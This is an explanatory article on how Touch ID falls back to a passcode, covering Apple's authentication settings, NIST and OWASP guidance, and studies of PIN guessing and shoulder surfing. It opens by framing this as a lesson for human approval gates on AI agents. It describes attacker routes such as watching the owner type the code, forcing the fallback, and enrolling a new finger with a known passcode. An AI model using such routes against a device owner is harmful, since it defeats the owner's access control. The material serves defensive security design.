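# Passcode fallback in fingerprint gates and its lesson for human approval of risky AI actions

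## How does a fingerprint check work, and why is there a passcode behind it?

Touch ID is the fingerprint reader in many of Apple's phones, tablets and computers. People use it to unlock the device, pay in shops, open locked notes and sign in to apps. In most cases, typing the passcode that protects the whole device also satisfies a Touch ID prompt, even though the prompt appears to require a fingerprint. Similar prompts now pause AI agents until a person approves. These agents are language models that act through software tools, for example by running commands or calling online services. There may be a second way past their prompts too.

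Apple still uses Touch ID in current products. Most recent iPhones use Face ID, which recognises the owner's face, but the iPhone Duo, the folding phone Apple announced in September, has a fingerprint sensor in its side button (Apple, 2026). The Duo was the first new iPhone with Touch ID since March 2022, according to MacRumors' *This Popular iPhone Feature Is Back After a Four-Year Hiatus* (2026).

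A gate is a check that someone must pass before an action goes ahead, such as the Touch ID prompt before a payment. A route is any way to make the action happen, whether or not it goes through the gate. A fallback is the alternative a system accepts or switches to when the first check fails or cannot run, or when the user refuses it. The fallback for Touch ID is the passcode, or the account password on a Mac. An approval gate holds an AI agent's action until a person, or a check standing in for one, allows it.

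Authentication means checking that whoever makes a request is who they claim to be, and official work already treats it as an issue for both phones and AI agents. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists what would count as strong authentication for an AI agent as an open question. That question is much closer to being settled for a person using a phone.

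### From the finger to a yes or no

A fingerprint check uses two pieces of hardware, a sensor and a processor called the Secure Enclave. Apple's *The Secure Enclave* describes this processor as isolated from the device's main processor, so that it can keep sensitive data safe even if an attacker has taken over the core of the operating system. The Secure Enclave compares the fingerprints and also holds the keys to the device's encrypted data.

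Before using the fingerprint check, the owner has to set a passcode and then enrol a finger. During enrolment, the Secure Enclave turns scans of the finger into a template, a mathematical description of the print, then encrypts and stores it. According to Apple's *About Touch ID advanced security technology*, the device keeps only this description, not an image of the finger.

When a finger later touches the sensor, the sensor takes a high-resolution image of small sections of the print and sends it to the Secure Enclave. If the sensor is part of the device, the image travels through the main processor, which cannot read it because it is encrypted. Apple's *Biometric security* explains that each sensor and its Secure Enclave receive a shared secret key at the factory, unique to that pair, and use it to agree on a new key that encrypts the traffic between them.

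The Secure Enclave then converts the image into a map of the angles of the fingerprint's ridges and discards the original scan. By design, this map lacks the fine detail needed to reconstruct the fingerprint. The Secure Enclave compares the map with the stored templates. If they are close enough, it unlocks the device or reports a match. Over time, the system adds newly seen parts of the finger to the stored template.

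An app that asked for the check gets very little back. It learns whether the authentication succeeded, as Apple's *Uses for Optic ID, Face ID, and Touch ID* sets out, and has no access to the fingerprint data. (Optic ID is the equivalent system for the iris, on Apple's headset.)

### False matches and false non-matches

The designers have to decide in advance how much difference between readings still counts as "close enough". *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), the NIST standard for authentication to US government online services, explains that the system needs this threshold because every reading of a finger contains some noise and people never present the finger in quite the same way twice. This leads to two kinds of error. A false match happens when the system accepts someone else's finger, and a false non-match happens when it rejects the rightful owner's.

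A stricter threshold makes false matches rarer and false non-matches more common. Temoshok and colleagues note that designers usually lean towards strictness because a rejected owner can often try again or use another method. The fallback is therefore part of why a fingerprint sensor can be strict.

According to *Optic ID, Face ID, Touch ID, passcodes, and passwords*, a page of Apple's security guide, a random person has less than a 1 in 50,000 chance of unlocking a device with one enrolled finger. With five enrolled fingers, the chance rises to as much as 1 in 10,000, as one would expect if each extra finger gives a stranger one more template to match by luck. After five failed attempts, the device requires the passcode, although it may offer the passcode sooner for convenience.

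1 in 10,000 is also the chance of guessing a random four-digit code on the first try, and it is the highest false match rate that the NIST standard permits. But these figures only cover strangers who try their own finger on the sensor, not people who set out to imitate the owner. Temoshok and colleagues give this limitation as a reason not to rely on the false match rate alone. They also point out that people leave fingerprints on the objects they touch, so a fingerprint is distinctive but hardly secret.

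The standard recommends a false non-match rate below 5 percent. Apple says users often want access to their devices more than a hundred times a day. At a 5 percent rate, the sensor would wrongly reject the owner about five times in a hundred touches. A good sensor may do far better, and a second touch will often succeed, but over months of use some owners will find that their finger does not work at all. Without another way in, they would be unable to use their own devices.

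### What the passcode does for the encryption

An iPhone would need a passcode even if its fingerprint sensor never rejected its owner, because some of the keys that encrypt its data are partly made from the passcode. Apple's *Passcodes and passwords* explains that the device mixes the passcode with an identifier unique to its chip, so an attacker has to try guesses on that device and cannot use a faster computer. The calculation is deliberately slow, at about 80 milliseconds per guess, so trying every six-character code made of lowercase letters and numbers would take more than five and a half years.

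A six-digit code has only a million possibilities, and trying them all at 80 milliseconds each would take less than a day. The main protection for such codes is a limit on guessing. On an iPhone's lock screen, the Secure Enclave imposes a one-minute delay after the fourth wrong attempt, and the delays grow to eight hours after the ninth. After the tenth, the device is disabled until someone connects it to a computer.

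A fingerprint is badly suited to making a key, because that requires exactly the same input every time and each scan of a finger is slightly different. Temoshok and colleagues similarly contrast biometric comparison, which is probabilistic, with the other means of authentication, which are deterministic, such as a typed code that is either right or wrong.

According to Apple, when Touch ID is off, locking the device discards the keys to its most strongly protected files, and only the passcode can restore them. When Touch ID is on, the device keeps those keys when it locks but encrypts them with another key, which it gives to the part of the Secure Enclave that handles fingerprints. A matching fingerprint releases that key, so it can only restore access that the passcode has already unlocked once.

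This explains why the device insists on the passcode after a restart, when the keys that Touch ID relies on are gone. It also insists on the passcode in several other situations that Apple specifies:

- when nobody has unlocked the device for more than 48 hours
- when the owner has not unlocked it with the passcode for 156 hours (six and a half days) and has not unlocked it with a finger or face in the last four hours
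- when the device has received a remote command to lock, or when a user has logged out of a Mac
- before someone updates the software, erases the device, changes the passcode settings or installs a configuration profile, which is a file that changes many settings at once

Adding or removing a fingerprint also requires the passcode, so Apple trusts the passcode more than the fingerprint for the operations that matter most to control of the device. Apple calls a strong passcode the foundation of the device's encryption and presents Touch ID as a convenience that makes a longer passcode tolerable, because the owner rarely has to type it.

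The word "fallback" is slightly misleading here, because a fingerprint check doesn't have to fail before someone can use the passcode. Apple says that users can enter the passcode "anytime" instead of using Touch ID. An app's developer can refuse the passcode for a particular action, but otherwise anyone who knows the code can go straight to it.

### Why the NIST standard insists on an alternative

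The arrangement seems to extend beyond one company. The NIST standard, which took its present form in July 2025, allows biometrics only in combination with a physical device that the user possesses, so a fingerprint alone is never enough. It also requires that the user always have a non-biometric alternative.

Temoshok and colleagues give several reasons for keeping biometrics in this limited role. Biometrics can be imitated, and the comparison is uncertain. They are also hard to replace. A service can cancel a stolen password and issue another, but the existing methods for cancelling a biometric template are not widely available. Storing biometric data also creates a privacy risk, especially in a central database.

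A phone can meet these rules by holding a cryptographic key that the user activates with a fingerprint or a code. The key proves to an online service that this particular phone is present. The standard allows the code to be the same one that unlocks the phone, as long as the user enters it again as a separate step. The code must have at least four characters, with six recommended, and the system may allow no more than ten wrong attempts in a row.

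The standard covers people logging in to government services over a network, and private organisations may adopt it voluntarily. It does not regulate phone lock screens, so it cannot be the reason Apple accepts the passcode. Still, it shows that specialists writing rules for a different setting also concluded that a biometric check needs a fallback, so it would be wrong to treat the passcode behind Touch ID as an oversight.

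The requirement doesn't specify the alternative, though. A password combined with a separate hardware key would satisfy it, as would other combinations that are harder to observe and steal than a short code typed on a screen. There is a strong case for having a fallback, but a passcode may not be good enough for every action.

### Authentication intent

A touch on the sensor also indicates that someone wanted the action to happen. The NIST standard calls this authentication intent, and a process demonstrates it if the user has to respond explicitly to each request. This is meant to make it harder for malicious software on a device to use the owner's credentials without the owner noticing. The standard recommends authentication intent at the middle of its three assurance levels and requires it at the highest.

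Recognising a person does not always show intent. A phone's front camera can capture its owner's face while the owner is reading the news, so Temoshok and colleagues require a deliberate act in such cases, such as tapping a button. Apple follows the same logic for payments. A buyer using Face ID in a shop has to double-click the side button as well as show a face. With Touch ID, a matching touch is enough, as Apple explains, because placing a finger on the sensor is already deliberate.

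Apple's *Secure intent and connections to the Secure Enclave* describes a physical link from a button to the Secure Enclave that bypasses the operating system. Apple calls this "secure intent" and designed it so that even software with full control of the operating system cannot fake the press.

Typing a code can also demonstrate intent, and the standard accepts re-entering the code for this purpose. The finger and the code therefore differ mainly in what they establish about identity. A matching finger indicates an enrolled person, with the small error rates above, whereas anyone who knows the code can enter it.

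An explicit response also does not guarantee that the person has thought about the request. One older login method sent a request to the user's phone and asked the user to compare two codes and approve. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, the web edition of the same rules, no longer allows this method. Attackers had learned to send repeated requests until the user approved one to make them stop, which is known as an authentication fatigue attack. The rules now require the user to transfer a code between the phone and the login session, which is difficult to do without taking part in that login.

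## Who decides whether the passcode may stand in for the finger?

Whoever builds a gate on an Apple device chooses whether the passcode will satisfy it. App developers make this choice through Local Authentication, the part of Apple's software that shows the Touch ID or Face ID prompt. The developer has to specify a policy for each check, and the two main policies treat the passcode differently.

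Under `deviceOwnerAuthentication`, the system tries a finger or face first and handles the fallback itself by asking for the passcode. The app gets the same "success" either way.

`deviceOwnerAuthenticationWithBiometrics` accepts only a finger or face. The prompt may still show a fallback button after several failed attempts, but tapping it does not bring up the passcode screen. Apple's *LAPolicy.deviceOwnerAuthenticationWithBiometrics* explains that the check fails and the app receives a `userFallback` error, meaning the user asked for another way in. Apple advises developers to then provide one, such as the app's own PIN or password.

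Under this policy, the passcode only turns Touch ID and Face ID back on after too many failed attempts in a row, even if they are spread across several prompts. The app still requires a matching finger after that.

A biometrics-only policy is therefore no stronger than whatever the app offers in place of the passcode. A developer who responds to `userFallback` with a four-digit PIN and no limit on guesses has made the gate weaker, since the device at least slows down people who guess its passcode. Other developers offer nothing. *Two Failed Attempts on iOS Biometrics Login Shows Unexpected Behavior*, from the login software company Auth0, describes an app in which users who failed twice could tap "Enter Password", but the prompt then disappeared and nothing else happened. Auth0 explains that this is expected because the app used the biometrics-only policy.

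The app's developer had not set a policy, so the software used its default. Auth0 lets developers switch to the policy that accepts the passcode, but some will presumably never look at the setting, so the supplier of the login software in effect decides for them.

Organisations that manage their staff's devices also have some say. According to Swif, which sells device-management software, they can turn off unlocking with Touch ID, leaving staff with only the passcode, or stop users from adding and removing fingerprints. On iPhones and iPads, this works only on "supervised" devices, which give the organisation extra control. But organisations can't make anyone use a fingerprint instead of the passcode. Applivery's *Passcode Policy*, from another such vendor, warns customers that Apple provides no setting that forces a user to enrol a finger or face.

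### A yes-or-no answer or a locked key

Apple's *LAContext* confirms that under both policies, the app gets only a yes or a no, plus a reason if the check failed. The app's code then has to act on that answer, usually with an "if" statement that shows the secret if the answer is yes.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free guides to software security, treats this as a weakness when nothing else protects the secret. Its *MASTG-DEMO-0041* presents a small sample app that contains a secret token. The app shows a prompt under the biometrics-only policy and displays the token if the check succeeds. It fails OWASP's test even though it refuses the passcode, because the token is inside the app the whole time, protected only by an "if" statement. An attacker who can tamper with the running app can make it behave as though the finger had matched.

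The alternative is to put the secret in the keychain, Apple's protected store for passwords and keys, and attach conditions to it. Apple's *Accessing Keychain Items with Face ID or Touch ID* sets out the sequence:

1. The app stores the item along with a rule about who may read it.
2. When the app later asks for the item, the keychain applies the rule and the system shows the prompt.
3. The Secure Enclave checks the finger and passes back a pass or fail.
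4. The keychain releases the item only after a pass.

An attacker gains much less here by tampering with an "if" statement in the app, because the app does not have the secret until the check succeeds.

Developers can also protect a private key that never leaves the Secure Enclave. The app sends data to the Secure Enclave, which returns a signature only after someone passes the check. Apple's *SecAccessControlCreateFlags*, the list of conditions a developer can attach to a keychain item, includes an option that permits this kind of signing. A remote service that verifies the signature then has evidence that someone passed the check, provided it knows how the app set up the key. With a yes-or-no prompt, the service has to rely on the app's report.

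None of this determines whether the passcode will work. Apple's own sample code for the keychain uses a setting that accepts the passcode as well as the fingerprint. The developer makes two separate choices and can easily get one right and the other wrong. A prompt that accepts only a fingerprint may control nothing more than an "if" statement, and a properly locked key may still open for anyone who knows the passcode.

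The sample code shows a third choice, which is to count a Touch ID unlock of the device within the last ten seconds as the check, so that the owner does not have to touch the sensor twice. Developers can extend this period to five minutes. During that time, the app can read the item without a new touch, so the owner's agreement to unlock the phone also counts as agreement to whatever the app does next.

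### Three settings for a locked item

Three of Apple's conditions are particularly relevant to the passcode. They differ in what they accept and in what happens when somebody adds a finger after the app has stored the item. Adding a finger requires the passcode, so anyone who knows the passcode and has the device can do it.

| Setting | What opens the item | What happens after someone adds a new finger |
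|---|---|---|
| `userPresence` | Any enrolled finger, or the passcode | The new finger opens the item, and so does the passcode |
| `biometryAny` | Any enrolled finger | The new finger opens the item |
| `biometryCurrentSet` | Only the fingers enrolled when the app stored the item | Nobody can open the item, including the owner |

Apple's *userPresence* defines that setting as `biometryAny` or the device passcode. The setting works even if the owner has never enrolled a finger, in which case only the passcode can open the item.

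`biometryAny` stops anyone from typing the passcode at the prompt. But Apple's *biometryAny* confirms that the item remains accessible when fingers are added or removed, so a thief who knows the passcode can enrol a finger and then use it in the app.

`biometryCurrentSet` prevents an attacker who has the passcode from gaining access by adding a fingerprint. OWASP's *MASTG-TEST-0270* gives this attack as the reason to use the setting. Any change to the enrolled fingers makes the stored item inaccessible, so the app has to verify the user's identity again and store a new item.

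Yes-or-no prompts have the same problem with new fingers. SwiftRocks' *Detecting TouchID fingerprint/FaceID face changes*, a guide for developers, says that an ordinary prompt accepts a newly added finger without alerting the app. To detect the change, the developer has to add another "if" to the app's own code, comparing a value the system provides with the one saved at the previous check. This value changes when someone adds or removes a finger.

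Under the strictest setting, an owner who enrols a second thumb for convenience loses access to the item just as a thief would. The owner also can't use the passcode when the sensor fails to read their finger. One developer wrote on Apple's developer forum that their security team wanted protection against a fingerprint added by "a hostile 3rd party", so they switched from `userPresence` to `biometryCurrentSet`. They then found that two failed attempts ended the check instead of leading to the passcode. The developer reported this as a problem, although it is how the setting should behave.

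Developers can put the passcode back, because Apple lets them join conditions with "or" and "and". In another forum thread, *SecAccessControlCreateWithFlags .or & .and*, a developer who tried several combinations reported that `biometryCurrentSet` or the passcode worked as expected. The "or" version rejects a thief's newly enrolled finger, but the thief had to know the passcode to enrol it and can type that instead. Joining the same two conditions with "and" should require both the finger and the passcode.

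Developers have to consider whether the passcode may stand in for the finger before they create the keychain item. In *Keychain ACLs*, a developer had a key with the `userPresence` setting and wanted to require the passcode sometimes and allow the finger at other times. Quinn, an engineer in Apple's developer support team, saw no way to do this.

The table shows the behaviour that Apple and OWASP document, but real devices sometimes depart from it. In *Keychain Item Invalidation After Interrupted Face ID Reset on iOS 18.3.1*, a developer's `biometryAny` items had become unreadable after an interrupted Face ID reset. Quinn replied that this looked like a bug, but that the exact behaviour of biometrics often changes between operating system releases. A developer who relies on one of these settings should probably retest it after each major update.

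### A worked example: Touch ID for sudo

On a Mac, the person who builds the gate can be the owner. `sudo` is a command that runs another command with administrator rights, after first checking who is asking. The rules for that check are in a short text file, and owners can add Touch ID to them. Once they have done so, these are the lines that decide the matter:

```
auth   sufficient   pam_tid.so
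auth   sufficient   pam_smartcard.so
auth   required     pam_opendirectory.so
```

Each line names a module, a small program that does one kind of check, and the word in the middle determines how much the check's result counts. The Mac works through the lines from top to bottom.

- **`pam_tid.so`** is the Touch ID module. "Sufficient" means that if the finger matches, the check is over and the command runs. If the finger doesn't match, or the user cancels, the Mac moves on to the next line.
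- **`pam_smartcard.so`** works in the same way for people who sign in with a smart card. For everyone else it fails, and the Mac moves on again.
- **`pam_opendirectory.so`** checks the account password. "Required" means that this check has to succeed if the Mac gets this far. No other module follows, so a wrong password ends in refusal.

Together, the three lines accept a fingerprint, a smart card or a password. Before the owner added Touch ID, `sudo` accepted only a smart card or a password. The fingerprint has made `sudo` quicker to use, but someone who knows the password can still use it as easily as before.

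The password prompt may appear even when the owner would rather use a fingerprint. For example, some software for external displays causes macOS to block Touch ID and ask for the password instead. The owner therefore only partly controls when a fingerprint is accepted, even though the prompt looks like a minor nuisance.

If the owner changed the Touch ID line from "sufficient" to "required", `sudo` would need a matching fingerprint and then a smart card or the password. This stricter rule would lock the owner out of `sudo` whenever the sensor was out of reach, such as when the laptop was closed and connected to a monitor. Anyone with administrator rights could undo the rule by editing the file.

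### What a website learns from a passkey

An online service is further from the sensor than an app and has less choice. Many services now accept passkeys, which replace a password with a pair of cryptographic keys. The private key stays with the user, usually on a phone or computer, and the service stores the matching public key. At login, the service sends a random challenge. The device asks the user to approve, then uses the private key to sign the challenge and some data about the login. The service checks the signature with the public key.

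The technical standard behind this is WebAuthn. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the main standards body for the web, approved the current version, *Web Authentication* (2026), in August. The signed data contains a "user verified" flag, which records whether the device checked who was using it. This check can use a PIN, a password or a biometric. On smartphones it is usually the screen lock, according to web.dev, Google's site for web developers, so either a biometric or the passcode will do.

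The flag is the same whether someone used a finger or typed a code, so it shows a service only that someone passed the device's check. W3C acknowledges in a note that several people may enrol their fingerprints on one device or know the same PIN, and that all of them can then access the same account.

A service that needs user verification has to require it and then check the response for the "user verified" flag. The default setting is "preferred", under which the device tries to verify the user but may go ahead without doing so. The signed data also includes a "user present" flag, but this shows only that somebody interacted with the device, which any passer-by could do.

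It can sometimes learn more from attestation, a signed statement about the make and properties of the device. This may help a company that issues one type of security key to all its staff. Attestation doesn't help with a phone that accepts either a fingerprint or a passcode, because knowing the phone's model doesn't reveal which of the two the user chose this time.

WebAuthn once had an optional feature for this purpose, the User Verification Method extension (Yubico, *Class Extensions.Uvm*). The working group dropped it from the draft standard in June 2024, but the record of the change, Cappalli's *remove UVM extension* (2024), includes no reason. Low adoption was probably the reason, since Lundberg (2023), one of the standard's editors, had explained a year earlier that the group removed a related extension because too few products implemented it. He added that extensions are optional by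 design, so the standard cannot require browsers or devices to support them.

A bank that wants a fingerprint for large transfers therefore can't rely on an ordinary passkey login to guarantee one. It would do better to put a key in its own app, protected by `biometryCurrentSet`, and require a signature from that key.

### What OWASP asks testers to look for

Security testers can often tell which choice an app's developer made by examining the finished app. OWASP's mobile testing guide lists the problem as *MASWE-0045*, "Fallback to Non-biometric Credentials Allowed for Sensitive Transactions". The entry is still a placeholder, but it gives `deviceOwnerAuthentication` as an example on iPhones and a similar setting on Android.

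The matching test is also a draft. OWASP's *MASTG-TEST-0268* has testers search an app's code for sensitive keychain items that rely on the passcode, or that accept it when the biometric check fails. OWASP's *MASTG-DEMO-0043* applies the test to a sample app, which fails because it stores its token in the keychain with `userPresence`. OWASP recommends `biometryAny` or `biometryCurrentSet` instead and considers the latter the most secure.

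Apple's own sample code uses the setting that fails here, but Apple is showing developers how to protect a keychain item in general, while OWASP is concerned with data that needs a biometric. Accepting the passcode is sensible for a shopping list. The developer has to judge which of the app's actions are too sensitive to allow it, and can't determine that from Apple's settings or a search of the code.

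OWASP's test for newly added fingers is stricter. An app fails if it protects any sensitive item with a setting other than `biometryCurrentSet`. An app that uses `biometryAny` would follow the advice on fallback but still fail this test. This test seems the better guide for sensitive actions, since a person with the passcode can get past `biometryAny` by enrolling a finger.

An app that passes both tests may still have a weak fallback of its own. After a failed fingerprint, it may accept a short PIN, or a password that anyone can reset from the email account on the same phone. Searching for Apple's settings will not reveal this, so a tester has to fail the fingerprint check and see what the app offers next.

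## How much weaker does the passcode route make the gate?

The weakest route into a phone depends a great deal on who is trying to get in. *Please enter your PIN* (2019), a poster from the usable-security conference SOUPS, applies a common saying about gates to phones: a lock screen with several ways in "can only be as secure as the weakest mechanism provided". The saying is nearly right as arithmetic, but it treats the weakest route as a fixed property of the phone.

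### Either check, or both

Suppose a stranger has a probability p of passing the fingerprint check and a probability q of passing the passcode check. Suppose also that the two are independent, so that the result of one tells us nothing about the result of the other. If either check is enough, the stranger stays out only by failing both, which has a probability of (1 − p)(1 − q). The chance of wrongful entry is therefore:

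1 − (1 − p)(1 − q) = p + q − pq

This is at least the larger of p and q, and at most their sum. The saying therefore slightly overstates the gate's strength, because the gate is at best as strong as its weakest route and usually a little weaker. With two routes the difference is small, since the sum is at most double the larger number. With many routes it can be much larger. Twenty independent routes that would each let a stranger in 1% of the time would together do so about 18% of the time.

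If the gate requires both checks, the chance of wrongful entry is pq, which is usually far smaller than either number alone.

A gate that accepts either check locks the owner out only when both fail, while one that requires both locks the owner out when either fails. Daugman's *Combining Multiple Biometrics* gives an example in which a weak check wrongly accepts 1 in 100 impostors and wrongly rejects 1 in 100 rightful users, and a stronger check makes each error 1 time in 1,000. Over 100,000 attempts by impostors and 100,000 by rightful users, the stronger check alone makes 200 mistakes. Accepting either check lets in 1,099 impostors and turns away one rightful user, and requiring both reverses those figures. Both combinations make 5.5 times as many mistakes as the stronger check alone, so Daugman advises against adding a weak check to a strong one unless the designer first adjusts the weak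 check's matching threshold. A passcode has no such threshold, but a longer code or fewer permitted guesses would have a similar effect.

The checks may not be independent. This matters little for a gate that accepts either check, because the chance of wrongful entry always lies between the larger of p and q and their sum. But it can make a gate that requires both much weaker. If everyone who can pass the harder check can also pass the easier one, the easier check adds nothing, and the chance of wrongful entry rises from pq to the smaller of p and q.

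For example, if a phone app asks for both the passcode and any enrolled finger, a thief who knows the passcode can enroll their own finger and pass both checks, unless the app uses `biometryCurrentSet`.

### Three cases for a stranger holding the phone

Apple allows a stranger five fingerprint attempts and ten passcode guesses. Each fingerprint attempt has a 1 in 50,000 chance of success, so five attempts have at most about a 1 in 10,000 chance, or 0.01%, if one finger is enrolled. With five enrolled fingers, the chance could reach 0.05%. The chance of guessing the passcode in ten tries depends on the passcode and what the stranger knows about it.

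| The code | Finger, five attempts | Code, ten guesses | Either is enough | Both required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, four digits | 0.01% | 0.1% | About 0.11% | 1 in 10 million |
| Random, six digits | 0.01% | 0.001% | About 0.011% | 1 in a billion |
| Any code the thief has watched the owner type | 0.01% | Close to 100% | Close to 100% | About 1 in 10,000 |

The last column assumes independence, so it doesn't apply where the thief can use the code to enrol a finger.

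A random four-digit passcode is ten times weaker than the fingerprint sensor, but a random six-digit passcode is ten times stronger. With the six-digit code, removing the passcode route would barely reduce the risk from a stranger, whereas removing the fingerprint sensor would cut it by about nine-tenths. If someone has watched the code being entered, the fingerprint check adds no protection against them.

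These figures also assume a stranger patient enough to make all ten guesses, which takes more than 12 hours under Apple's current delays, though the first four involve no waiting. An owner can also set the device to erase itself after the tenth wrong code. All of this depends on the guessing limit working, and someone with forensic tools that bypass it would have a much easier task.

Which route is weaker depends on the attacker. *On the Impact of Touch ID on iPhone Passcodes* (Cherapau, Muslukhov et al., 2015) mentions a boy who unlocked his sleeping father's iPhone with the father's thumb. The fingerprint was the weak route for him, and a 1 in 50,000 false match rate was irrelevant because he was using the right thumb. A partner who knows the passcode can just enter it. In the paper's online survey, 60% of the 374 iPhone users reported sharing their passcode with somebody, most often a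 partner or another family member.

### Guessing the codes that people choose

The first two rows of the table apply to random codes, but few people choose theirs at random. Markert, Bailey and colleagues (2020), in *This PIN Can Be Easily Guessed*, asked 1,220 people to choose a PIN on their own phone, as if for unlocking it. The researchers then simulated an attacker who knows nothing about the owner and tries the most common codes first. They ranked four-digit codes using some 204,000 PINs that an iPhone app had collected, and six-digit codes using digit sequences in leaked passwords.

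Ten guesses were enough to find 4.6% of the four-digit codes and 6.5% of the six-digit ones. The difference was not statistically significant, so the study gives no good reason to think that six digits are worse, but it found no benefit from them either. Ten guesses should find a random four-digit code 0.1% of the time and a random six-digit code 0.001% of the time. A four-digit code that a person chose is therefore about 46 times as likely to be guessed in ten tries as a random one, and a six-digit code about 6,500 times as likely.

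In the second case, a typical human-chosen six-digit code therefore makes the passcode the weaker route by a factor of about 650. Markert and colleagues suggest that people have plenty of memorable four-digit numbers, such as dates, but fewer six-digit ones, so they fall back on sequences like 123456.

Participants knew they were in a study, and a code invented for five minutes' use may differ from one that protects a real phone, though some said they had used their real code. There is less evidence from actual phones, but it is similar. *Someone Definitely Used 0000* (Bailey, Munyendo and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier work by Roberts and colleagues, who bought 228 phones at US police auctions. They opened 4.8% of the phones by trying common PINs and patterns, and another 21.5% had no PIN or pattern. It isn't clear how many of the locked phones used a PIN, so the 4.8% may be close to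 the laboratory figure only by coincidence.

Attackers can guess PINs without a database of leaked passwords. Bailey and colleagues asked 210 ordinary people to choose a PIN and then make five guesses at other participants' PINs. They combined the guesses into one list and tried it on the codes from the 2020 study. The first 30 guesses opened 8.1% of the four-digit codes and 9.6% of the six-digit ones, slightly more than the data-driven attacker opened. Bailey and colleagues also report that novices can guess the PIN of about one stranger in eight. This figure appears to count every PIN that any participant guessed, 14 out of 105 in the four-digit group, so it overstates how often one person would succeed with five guesses.

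iPhones warn owners who pick a common code. Markert and colleagues built a machine that typed every possible code into an iPhone and photographed the screen. They found that the warning covered 274 four-digit codes and 2,910 six-digit ones. Lists of this size made no measurable difference to an attacker with a limited number of guesses. About two-thirds of the participants who saw the warning and could ignore it did.

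A compulsory ban on 2,740 four-digit codes worked far better. After 100 guesses, the attacker had opened 1 of 127 phones, compared with 39 of 231 without the ban. But participants needed about three tries to find an acceptable code, and the researchers estimated that banning around a tenth of all four-digit codes would be a better compromise. A ban can therefore make the passcode route considerably harder to guess without lengthening the code.

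### Watching somebody type

None of this helps once a thief has seen the code. How often a glance is enough depends on the conditions, and two experiments give a range. In *Towards Baselines for Shoulder Surfing on Mobile Authentication*, Aviv, Wolf and Davin (2017) showed 1,173 people online videos of somebody entering a code, filmed from above and from behind either shoulder. After one viewing, the watchers reproduced 34.9% of four-digit codes and 10.9% of six-digit codes.

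The videos made the task too hard. In *Comparing Video Based Shoulder Surfing with Live Simulation*, Aviv, Wolf and Kuber (2018) repeated part of the experiment with 36 people who stood behind a seated researcher. Each watcher had only one chance to write down the code.

| What the watcher saw in person | Four-digit codes recovered | Six-digit codes recovered |
|---|---|---|
| One entry | 80.2% | 43.8% |
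| Two entries from the same side | 97.0% | 64.1% |
| Two entries from different sides | 94.4% | 86.1% |

The researchers think that seeing in three dimensions helps people follow a thumb across a keypad. The live figures probably overstate the danger on a street or in a bar, because the watchers knew when to look, stood close and faced a victim who didn't try to hide the screen. The test app also showed each digit briefly, which made the passcode easier to read than on a screen that shows only dots. But a real thief who misreads one digit may have several more guesses, and these watchers had none.

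Two extra digits made no measurable difference against an attacker guessing from a list of common codes, but they nearly halved the success rate of an onlooker who saw the code entered once in person. Most of that benefit disappeared when the onlooker saw it entered twice from different sides.

Even the lowest of these rates, 10.9% from a single video, is about a thousand times the 0.01% chance that a stranger's finger will match. A thief who can first watch the owner enter the passcode will therefore almost always do better with the passcode, as the thefts reported in 2023 showed.

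### Does a fingerprint sensor lead people to choose worse codes?

If having a fingerprint sensor leads people to choose a weaker passcode, adding the sensor makes the passcode route less secure too. *Using Fingerprint Authentication to Reduce System Security* (Wimberly and Liebrock, 2011) proposed that a visible security feature may make users more confident and therefore less careful. Cherapau and colleagues cite earlier research that found people chose weaker passwords when a system also checked a biometric. That system required both checks, though, so a weak password did less harm than it would on a phone that accepts either.

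The 2019 poster reports a survey of 200 phone users in the United States, of whom 145 unlocked their phones with a fingerprint or their face. Eighty of those 145 (55%) agreed that they had chosen an easy-to-remember code because they mostly used biometrics. These are self-reports, and the survey supplied the explanation for participants to agree with. A code that is easy to remember also isn't necessarily easy to guess. We can't tell from the survey what the same people would have chosen on a phone without a sensor.

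Cherapau and colleagues compared people who used Touch ID with people who didn't. They surveyed 90 iPhone owners in public places in Vancouver, interviewed 21 more and then surveyed 374 online. Participants revealed only the structure of their code, such as four digits, or six lower-case letters and a number. The researchers used this to calculate the search space in bits, as L × log₂N for a code of L characters drawn from an alphabet of N. A four-digit code comes to about 13.3 bits.

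In the online survey, passcodes averaged 14.6 bits with Touch ID and 14.1 without, a difference that was not significant. The data were compatible with an advantage of at most 1.9 bits for Touch ID users, which would make the search space less than four times as large. Apple had hoped that people would adopt much stronger passcodes once they had the sensor, but they had not done so, at least as of 2015.

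The 2015 and 2019 results are compatible. Cherapau and colleagues could see that somebody used four digits but not whether the digits were 1234 or something less obvious, so their method would miss the kind of carelessness that the later survey covered. Their participants also chose whether to use Touch ID, so users and non-users may have differed in other ways. This evidence leaves open whether the sensor makes codes worse, but the sensor fairly clearly did not make them much better.

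The interviews suggest that confusion was one reason. Nine of the 21 participants misunderstood how the fingerprint and the passcode work together, and some believed that the fingerprint alone protected a stolen phone. One said, "They cannot open my phone without my finger." Other interviewees, and more than 30% of the online participants, did not know that an iPhone accepts a longer password. At the time, iPhones offered only a four-digit code during setup. Apple made six digits the default later that year.

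### Forced fallback

A failed finger attempt, which the calculation has so far treated as wasted, can help an attacker because it changes what the owner does next. Anyone who picks up the phone can use up the five attempts with their own finger. When the owner comes back, they have to type the code, possibly in front of the person who caused the failures. *Please enter your PIN* describes this as a bypass attack, in which the attacker makes the fingerprint check unavailable at a convenient moment rather than defeating it.

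In the formula, the attack raises q without changing p, because an attacker who had little chance of guessing the code now has a chance of seeing it. The five-attempt limit, which protects the owner against false matches, also makes this attack possible.

The poster's survey offers some evidence that owners would not notice that a request for the code had been forced. Of the 145 biometric users, 97 (67%) said they did not always know why their phone was asking for the code, and 135 of all 200 participants said they occasionally or often left their phone unattended. The researchers infer that most people don't question the request. But the survey again relied on self-reports and didn't observe how anyone responded to a forced request. Even a suspicious owner has to enter the code to use the phone, although they could first move somewhere private.

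The poster suggests that the lock screen show why the code is required and, where something looks unusual, mention the last unlock. An owner who reads that somebody has just failed five fingerprint attempts has a reason to look around before typing. The poster also proposes codes that are harder to observe. Such designs have usually been too slow for everyday unlocking, but that matters less for a method people use only occasionally.

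### What the fingerprint check gives back

How much the passcode weakens the gate depends on the comparison. Ten guesses open a phone with a typical human-chosen four-digit code 4.6% of the time. Adding such a code to a gate that accepts only the finger raises a stranger's chance of getting in from 0.01% to about 4.6%. Adding the finger to a phone that has only the code raises it from 4.6% to about 4.61%. The first comparison is the right one for an app that guards a bank transfer and could refuse the passcode. The second is closer to the choice somebody faces when setting up a phone, which will have a passcode anyway.

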